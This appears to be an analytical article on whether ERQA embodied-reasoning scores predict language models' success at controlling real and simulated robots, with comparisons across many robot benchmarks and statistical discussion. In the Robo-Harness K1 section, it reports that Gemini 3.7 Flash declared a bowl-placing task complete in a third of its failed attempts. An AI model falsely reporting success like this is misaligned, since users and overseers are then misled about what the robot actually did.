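In the history test, Astra had to put a block into a box with a fitted opening. In both layouts where it failed, it picked up the block but then kept repeating nearly the same placing movement. Each new picture was presumably clear enough, but the model had no record that it had already tried this movement and failed.

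The depth result is the most relevant to ERQA. Without depth readings, Astra had to judge distances from ordinary pictures, as a model does on ERQA's questions about where a gripper will end up. It still succeeded most of the time, and according to 新智元 the average run got shorter. Good visual judgment can make up for a missing sensor, so whatever ERQA measures probably helps somewhat here. Nothing in ERQA corresponds to the other two removals, because a model never sees the result of its answer.

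### A simulated humanoid and newer models

Artificial Analysis followed its arm test with AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 on 25 November. Models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with a different layout, lighting and task details. A model that writes good notes after a failure can do better next time, so the benchmark does not test zero-shot control.

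The company highlighted three leading models, none of them Argon. All three came out after Google's claim.

| Model | Score with partial credit | Fully successful attempts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable by 18 points in success rate but by only 13.5 in score, because Fable failed more often and each failure earned partial credit, about a quarter of the points on average. By the rough formula for independent scores, the 18-point lead is about 2.6 standard errors. Fable and Sol differ by two attempts, a gap that chance could easily produce.

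The results by task show a split like the one in RoboColiseum. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on two of the three tasks that the company classes as embodied reasoning: playing a given melody on a toy piano and adding a number on an abacus. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without moving a package. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model put any laundry in the washing machine. A model can work out the sum before the robot touches the abacus, whereas much of the difficulty of handling a soft shirt begins after the robot grasps it.

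### Coding ability as a predictor

ERQA is useful for choosing a robot's model only if models that score higher on it generally control robots better. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tested this idea with coding benchmarks instead of ERQA. Its paper *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into a Robot Intelligence Index, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of outscoring a rival on the same test. Across 21 language models, rank on 13 coding benchmarks and rank on the index had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

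There is an obvious reason for the link. Many of these models control a robot by writing code, so a better programmer has an advantage even if it sees no better. A correlation as high as 0.81 still leaves room for large exceptions, and the newest models include several:

| From | To | Average coding percentile | Change in robot rating | Equivalent change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 → 86 | +317 | About 6 times |
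| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 → 84 | +70 | About 1.5 times |

Google's next model improved much more at coding than OpenAI's did and much less at controlling robots. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict. Adding a measure of general intelligence to the prediction reduces the gap only to 362. Playground suspects companies are now training general models specifically for robot use, but acknowledges public results can't establish the cause.

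The 0.81 is a result for coding, so it can't be used for ERQA. Repeating the calculation for ERQA would require comparable scores for a similar number of models, which are hard to assemble from what Google and outside testers have published.

Playground's article also suggests that a top-ranked model can still be far from useful in practice. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, the best language model completed about one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens. Those totals appear to include the failures, so a single attempt would take roughly 3 minutes and cost roughly $12.

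### An earlier mismatch: passing the butter

For an older set of models, ERQA can be compared directly with a robot test. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) had six models control a small wheeled robot in a home-like setting. The robot had no arm, so the test needed no VLA and measured only the controlling model's decisions. The model could drive, turn, take photographs, read a map and exchange messages with people. One task was to work out which of several packages probably contained butter, and another was to notice that the person waiting for the butter had moved. Each model tried all six tasks five times.

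The table has the four models for which ERQA scores appeared earlier. All four ERQA scores are with thinking on.

| Model | ERQA | Butter-Bench | Successful runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 30% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 40% | 12 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 54.8% | 27% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.8% | 37% | 11 |

The rank correlation between the two columns of percentages is zero, but four models are too few to conclude much from this, and moving one model would change the correlation a lot. The ERQA score for Claude Opus 4.1 is also suspiciously low. If that model belonged at the top of the ERQA list, the correlation would be 0.4.

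Sharrock and colleagues noted that the specialist Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did worse than the general Gemini 2.5 Pro. They concluded that training for embodied reasoning "does not seem to radically improve practical intelligence", by which they meant coping with the messiness of the physical world. Their results don't support a much stronger conclusion, because the difference is only four runs out of 30, or about 1.1 standard errors. ER 1.5 also responded about as fast as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that it was based on that smaller model. If so, Pro may have done better because it is larger, and the special training may have helped ER 1.5 without making up the difference.

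GPT-5, the ERQA leader in this group, identified the butter package in three of five runs, while Opus never did. But GPT-5 failed every time at planning a long route in stages. No model ever detected that the person had moved, which three human operators noticed every time. Opus had the best planning score, at three out of five, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute that to luck, because the robot had drifted around a corner during failed attempts until it was close enough to the kitchen.

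### The rankings side by side

For the models of October 2026, the comparison looks like this. The numbers in brackets are positions among the models listed.

| Model | ERQA | AA-Robotics v0.1 | RoboColiseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87%, the best by Google's account | 55.3 (3) | 66.9 (4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | No score in Google's text | 69.4 (1) | 76.0 (2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No score in Google's text | 64.6 (2) | 70.9 (3) |
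| Claude Opus 5.5 | No score in Google's text | 48.8 (4) | 76.3 (1) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No score in Google's text | 46.3 (5) | Not in the comparison |

If Google's claim is right and covers these models, Argon's first place on ERQA did not carry over to either robot test. The two robot tests disagree with each other just as badly. Of the four models in both tests, Opus ranked last on the real arm and first in the simulation, and the rank correlation between the tests is −0.2. The mismatch is therefore not due to ERQA alone, since no written test could have predicted both orders.

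Astra beat Sol and Sol beat Argon in both tests. This agreement is some evidence for that order because the setups were so different. One test used a real arm with a separate coding harness for each model, and the other used a simulator with a shared harness. How Argon ranks relative to Opus is unclear.

The harness probably explains some of the disagreement over Opus. On the real arm, a model that wrote better control programs could do more with the same visual ability, whereas Agent2Act did much of the work of turning decisions into motion for every model. A shared harness is fairer in one sense, but it can still suit one model better than another. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) studied the harness's effect directly by giving models several levels of control over the same kinds of robots.

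The choice of tasks may matter even more. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes trials in which Astra controlled a real arm. Astra put a red block in a bowl 19 times out of 20, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only 2 times out of 20. It would score 95% on a benchmark made of tasks like the first and 10% on one made of tasks like the second. Swapping a few tasks can easily reverse the ranking of two models with different strengths, as removing the pot task would for Argon and Sol on RoboColiseum's manipulation track.

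Partial credit also makes the real-arm results less certain. Suppose one model stands the mug up in five of ten attempts and earns no credit in the others, for a score of 50. A second succeeds in four and earns half credit for a firm grip in the other six, for a score of 70. The second model scores higher, although the first is better at standing the mug up. Argon's 6.5-point lead over Opus could come from a similar difference in partial credit.

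By the formula for independent scores, if two models succeed about 60% of the time, a tester would need about 94 attempts with each to distinguish a 14-point gap in success rate from luck. That is the size of the gap in points between Astra and Argon. A 4-point gap, the size of Sol's overall lead over Argon in RoboColiseum, would take about 1,150 attempts with each model. Fewer could be enough if the tester gives partial credit, which usually varies less than plain success or failure, and uses identical scenes. Huang and colleagues used identical scenes and the same random seed for all four models, but they ran each case only once.

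## What comes between a correct answer and a completed robot task

A robot can fail a task in several ways even after the model answers correctly, so Argon's modest results on robots don't prove that ERQA measures the wrong abilities. How much a correct answer helps depends on how the model connects to the robot. A model can write the movements itself, write them with the help of measuring tools, give instructions to a trained policy, or become part of a new VLA. Researchers have tested all four arrangements, though mostly with models other than Argon.

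### When the model writes the movements

In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google argued that better embodied reasoning leads to better control. It had Gemini 2.0 Flash and its specialist version, the first Gemini Robotics-ER, control a simulated robot with two arms. The models wrote code that could move each gripper to a position, open or close it, and read the robot's state. They had no separate vision software, so when the code needed the location of a banana, the model writing the code had to supply it. After each piece of code ran, the model got new images and could change its plan.

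In a second setup, the team put ten demonstrations of the task in the prompt, and the model wrote gripper positions instead of code. The table gives the percentage of 50 attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Flash, no examples | ER, no examples | Flash, ten examples | ER, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a banana | 34 | 86 | 94 | 96 |
| Put a mug on a plate | 46 | 72 | 36 | 74 |
| Put a bowl on a rack | 24 | 60 | 16 | 36 |
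| Pass a banana between hands | 26 | 54 | 94 | 96 |
| Pack a toy in a box | 0 | 0 | 26 | 54 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 27 | 53 | 51 | 65 |

Without examples, the extra training nearly doubled the success rate. Google described this as a strong correlation between embodied reasoning and control, but two models are too few to establish a correlation. The ER model's known advantage was also in pointing, which the code needed to place a gripper. The experiment is therefore good evidence that locating things precisely helps a robot, but much weaker evidence that choosing the right option does.

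Ten demonstrations improved Flash's average almost as much as the extra training had. On a real robot, they raised the ER model's success rate from 25% to 65%. The model never folded a dress without them, mainly because its grasps were not precise enough, but succeeded in five of nine attempts with them.

Newer models scored much lower when Berman and colleagues removed the code. In one set of tasks from Embody, their test suite at Anthropic, models moved a simulated arm in a kitchen, for instance to put a plate on the stove. The model chose one hand movement, received new images and force readings, and then chose the next. The simulator paused while the model generated each response. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several models completed none. Many attempts completed part of a task. Claude Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos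 Preview but finished fewer tasks.

Extra thinking, which raises ERQA scores, did not make a major difference for the Claude models on these arm tasks. The researchers also tried replacing the images with scene descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, the best of their models at answering questions about pictures. Older Claude models improved, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse than with the images. The descriptions therefore helped only the models that were poor at reading images.

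### When the model can measure the scene

Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller Google model, often chose the right action but misjudged exactly where to perform it. *Robo-Harness K1* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to put a bowl on a plate. The model identified the right bowl and plate, then moved the gripper back and forth across 14 centimeters in six consecutive commands while trying to center it over the bowl. In a third of its failed attempts, the model reported the task complete.

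K1 is a harness that lets the model measure the scene before and after each movement. For the bowl, a typical sequence would be:

1. The model requests a search for "bowl". Image software outlines the candidates on the picture, and the model picks one.
2. The model selects a pixel on the bowl. The harness reads the depth there and uses the camera's lens data and position to calculate the point's location in three dimensions.
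3. Another program proposes ways for the hand to grip the measured surface, and the model chooses one.
4. The model moves the arm, making fine corrections of at most 3 centimeters in each direction, and measures again.

Li and colleagues ran both Flash and GPT-6 Astra on the same 60 simulated tasks, with and without these tools.

| Model | Camera images only | With K1 | Completed only with K1 | Completed only without K1 |
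|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10 (16.7%) | 43 (71.7%) | 34 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 (63.3%) | 56 (93.3%) | 20 | 2 |

Flash with tools beat Astra without them by only five tasks, about one standard error. The benefit of the tools is much clearer, with McNemar's test giving a z of 5.6 for Flash and 3.8 for Astra. The depth readings came from the simulator, and a real depth camera would be less accurate, although K1 also completed eight of nine trials on a real arm.

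The same pattern appears in Embody. Mythos Preview's success on ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a small cursor on the picture and get the name and distance of whatever was there. Coloring the whole picture by depth made little difference, so a model may need one specific number more than a richer view.

A task can also fail when the model identifies an object correctly but misjudges its position. Berman and colleagues had Opus 4.6 steer a real four-legged robot with a crosshair drawn on its camera view. The model recognized a small trash can, noted that it was to the left of the crosshair and concluded the way was clear. The can was directly in front of the robot, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of meters.

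Argon made a similar mistake in a test that, like ERQA, involves no robot. *VRBench* (Chen, Shen et al., 2026) gave nine models three pictures of a simulated kitchen and had them write a whole arm movement in advance. Each plan listed 36 hand positions, the angle of the hand, and when to open or close the gripper. Software checked whether the plan reached the right objects in the right order, and whether the arm could follow it without hitting anything.

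Argon came seventh, with 31.9 points out of 100. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 54.7 and Astra had 53.6. One task was to press a piece of chicken with a spatula. Argon correctly closed the gripper before pressing, but closed it 14.9 centimeters from the part of the handle that counted as a valid grip. Argon's paths were easy for the arm to follow, second only to Fable's, but they scored poorly mostly because they led to the wrong places.

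Argon's low VRBench score is harder to attribute to thinking settings than its last place in RoboColiseum, where its rivals had a higher setting. In VRBench, Argon, Fable and Astra all ran at medium effort. Unlike ERQA, VRBench offers no answer options, and Argon's score suggests that an ERQA lead can disappear without them.

### When a trained policy does the moving

When a vision-language-action (VLA) model controls the robot's movement, a model like Gemini 4 Argon mainly has to choose the next step and judge whether the last one worked. Those tasks are closer to ERQA's questions than controlling movement is, so better answers should help more in this setup.

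Google's own comparison fits this. Hansen and Xu had Gemini Robotics ER 2 and its predecessor, ER 1.6, direct a real robot's VLA, a simulated VLA and a person operating a robot by remote control. ER 2 did better with all three. The test with the human operator is the most informative, because a person can handle the grasping, so most remaining failures should come from the model's instructions. ER 2 also led ERQA at the time, but Google had also improved ER 2's use of live video. Google gave the size of the gains only in a chart image.

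RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that depend on memory, offers actual numbers. In one task, the robot has to find an object after containers have covered it and moved. Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, divided the work among three models:

- Astra looks at pictures of what has happened so far and writes one instruction, usually with the position of the target in the current image.
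- π0.5, a VLA, carries out the instruction in short bursts of 16 steps.
- A small Qwen model checks after each burst whether the instruction is complete. If not, π0.5 continues. If so, Astra writes the next one.

Astra therefore had to respond an average of only 3.6 times per attempt. The table compares this system with published results for other ways of instructing π0.5.

| Source of the instructions | Success rate |
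|---|---|
| None beyond the original task | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, trained on RoboMME | 32.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with the Qwen monitor | 79.1% |
| Correct instructions supplied by the simulator | 84.1% |

The choice of planner can matter a great deal, although these systems also differ in the images they receive and how often they replan. Astra's result was only 5 points below the result with perfect instructions, so better reasoning could add little. Fixing most of the remaining failures would require a better policy.

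Gemini 2.5 Pro's result casts some doubt on ERQA as a guide to robot performance. π0.5 did worse with Gemini's instructions than with the original task description alone. The small Qwen model did almost three times as well after training on the benchmark, even though its ordinary version scored 8 or 9 points below Gemini on ERQA. Knowing which instructions the policy could follow probably mattered more than general skill with images.

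Weak planners also reduced a robot's success in a follow-up to VRBench. Chen and colleagues had six of their nine models direct π0.5 on the same 50 tasks. Argon was not one of the six. π0.5 completed 21 tasks on its own, but fewer under three of the six planners. The models finished in the same order as on the written plans, from Astra with 29 completed tasks to GPT-6 Luna with 14. That agreement is encouraging for written tests, at least for those that require coordinates.

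Embody's models had the same trouble with a different VLA, MolmoAct. They could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed, and on familiar tasks they all did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview overrode it too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete, Mythos Preview solved a significant share, so good reasoning is most useful on tasks that the policy's training doesn't cover.

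The policy can also limit a strong model. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested Astra on RoboMME without a VLA. Astra commanded the robot's hand directly and succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, or 92.1%. That is 13 points higher than the three-model system, though differences in the control software may explain part of the gap. *LogLook* (2026) reports a similar success rate of 93.5% with direct control. It also found that when a learned policy moved the robot, the policy's own failures determined which attempts failed.

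### When the model becomes part of a VLA

Developers usually build a VLA by taking a VLM, adding a part that outputs movements and training the result on robot recordings. Only Google could build a VLA from Argon, which is proprietary, but experiments with open models test whether a VLM that answers questions well makes a good foundation for a VLA.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied only the VLM. They added the same small output module to nine models, trained each on the same recordings and tested them in three simulators. In one, Calvin, models that answered questions about pictures better also controlled the robot better. In the other two, SimplerEnv and Libero, there was no apparent relationship. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv.

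Three of the models have ERQA scores from Alibaba, which allows a direct comparison. The ERQA scores below are without thinking.

| Qwen3-VL model | ERQA | Calvin, tasks completed out of 5 | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 28.3% | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| 4 billion | 41.3% | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| 8 billion | 45.8% | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |

The three models rank in the same order on SimplerEnv as on ERQA, but with only 96 attempts per model, the gap between the smallest and largest models is about 1.3 standard errors. On Libero, with 500 attempts each, the model with the lowest ERQA score leads the one with the highest by about three standard errors. Three models from one family are too few to settle the matter, but these results don't support using ERQA for this choice.

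Extra training on questions didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models on several collections of questions about robots and spatial reasoning. One collection raised a model's score on that collection's own test by 60%, but every resulting VLA did about the same as the original on Calvin or slightly worse.

They traced much of the problem to the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns pixels into features. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen3-VL model to predict recorded robot movements from real photographs, then built a VLA on it while keeping the encoder fixed. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the encoder had been trained on the movements, but was almost unchanged at 28.0% when only the language part had been. Features sufficient for answering questions may leave out details needed to control a gripper.

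Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, tried to measure those details without training a VLA. They found which pictures and instructions from robot recordings a model represented as similar, then checked whether the robot had also moved similarly in those cases. Across eight of the VLMs from *VLM4VLA*, this measure had a correlation of 0.68 with the success of the finished VLA, while question-answering scores had a correlation of −0.15. With only eight models, the 95% interval for the question-answering correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.6, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible.

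Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Vlaser*, included ERQA in their tests. They trained a small model, InternVL3-2B, on a large collection of embodied reasoning questions. Its average on 12 benchmarks rose from 15.2 to 45.3, but its ERQA score only from 31.5% to 35.8%. They also built VLAs on several versions of it:

| Training before the robot recordings | Single-arm tasks | Two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
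| None beyond the original model | 41.8% | 55.8% |
| General embodied reasoning questions | 43.2% | 54.5% |
| Questions about the test robots' own surroundings | 65.1% | 67.5% |

Questions based on what the robot would see helped a lot, but general questions made almost no difference. In *VLM4VLA*, however, even a question set that used pictures from Calvin itself did not help. The two projects may disagree because they used different questions and different ways of producing movements.

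Other researchers have found that better VLMs do make better VLAs. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) reports a consistent trend in favor of more capable models. *VLA Foundry* (2026) describes a policy built on Qwen3-VL 2B that beat the developers' earlier policy by more than 20 points, though the new VLM was larger as well as stronger. Large differences in VLM quality may matter even if small differences among good models do not. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared PaliGemma2 with the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on real robots. Gemma 4 was strong on structured tasks, but only PaliGemma2 had any success folding a shirt.

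Robot training can also erase what the VLM knew, so its skill at answering questions may not carry over to robot tasks. *Actions as Language* (2025) calls this a common problem and avoids it by writing movements in ordinary language. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) reports that policies that kept training on pictures and text while learning to move did better on both VLM benchmarks and unfamiliar robot tasks. The type of question matters too. *LAP* (2026) trained a model to describe the movement between two consecutive pictures, which raised success on two different robots.

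### What an ERQA score can predict

The evidence is strongest for choosing the right object and putting steps in order. Flash named the correct bowl before missing it, and Argon correctly identified when to close the gripper on the spatula. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar strength in three general models that controlled robots. It estimated each model's overall ability and used that to predict scores on different kinds of task. The general models scored 12 points higher than predicted on open-ended tasks and 4 points higher on memory tasks, but 7 points lower on tasks that needed precision. Three models on one benchmark are a small sample, and none of this work compares ERQA scores with success at each stage of a task.

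ERQA should also give some indication of whether a model can notice failure, since some of its questions are about contact or progress. But a robot also has to change what it is doing when something goes wrong. In one of K1's failures, the measurements showed that a plate was 6.7 centimeters out of line, and the arm was barely responding to corrections. The model kept sending the same kind of correction until time ran out.

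We can infer much less about grasping and contact from a high score. In VRBench, Astra's plan for putting a piece of cake in a mixer bowl scored 99.6 out of 100, but when π0.5 carried out the task, the cake slipped from the gripper and landed beside the bowl. In RoboMME, the three-model system fitted a peg into a hole in only 9 of 50 attempts. Even with excellent measurements from K1, Flash passed an object from one arm to the other only 5% of the time.

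ERQA doesn't measure how quickly a model answers. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that 30 seconds of simulated walking required 250 replies from Astra. Each reply took nearly 40 seconds, so the simulator was paused for about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. Chen, Fang and Liu also had to pause their simulator, because in early runs without pauses, π0.5 usually used up all its allotted steps before Astra had answered.

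Reliability is harder still, because errors accumulate over a task. If a job has ten steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes about 60% of jobs. To finish 95%, it needs to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. Simulated robots can often recover from mistakes by trying again, but *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that this was much harder for real robots, because of safety and mechanical limits and the need to act in real time.
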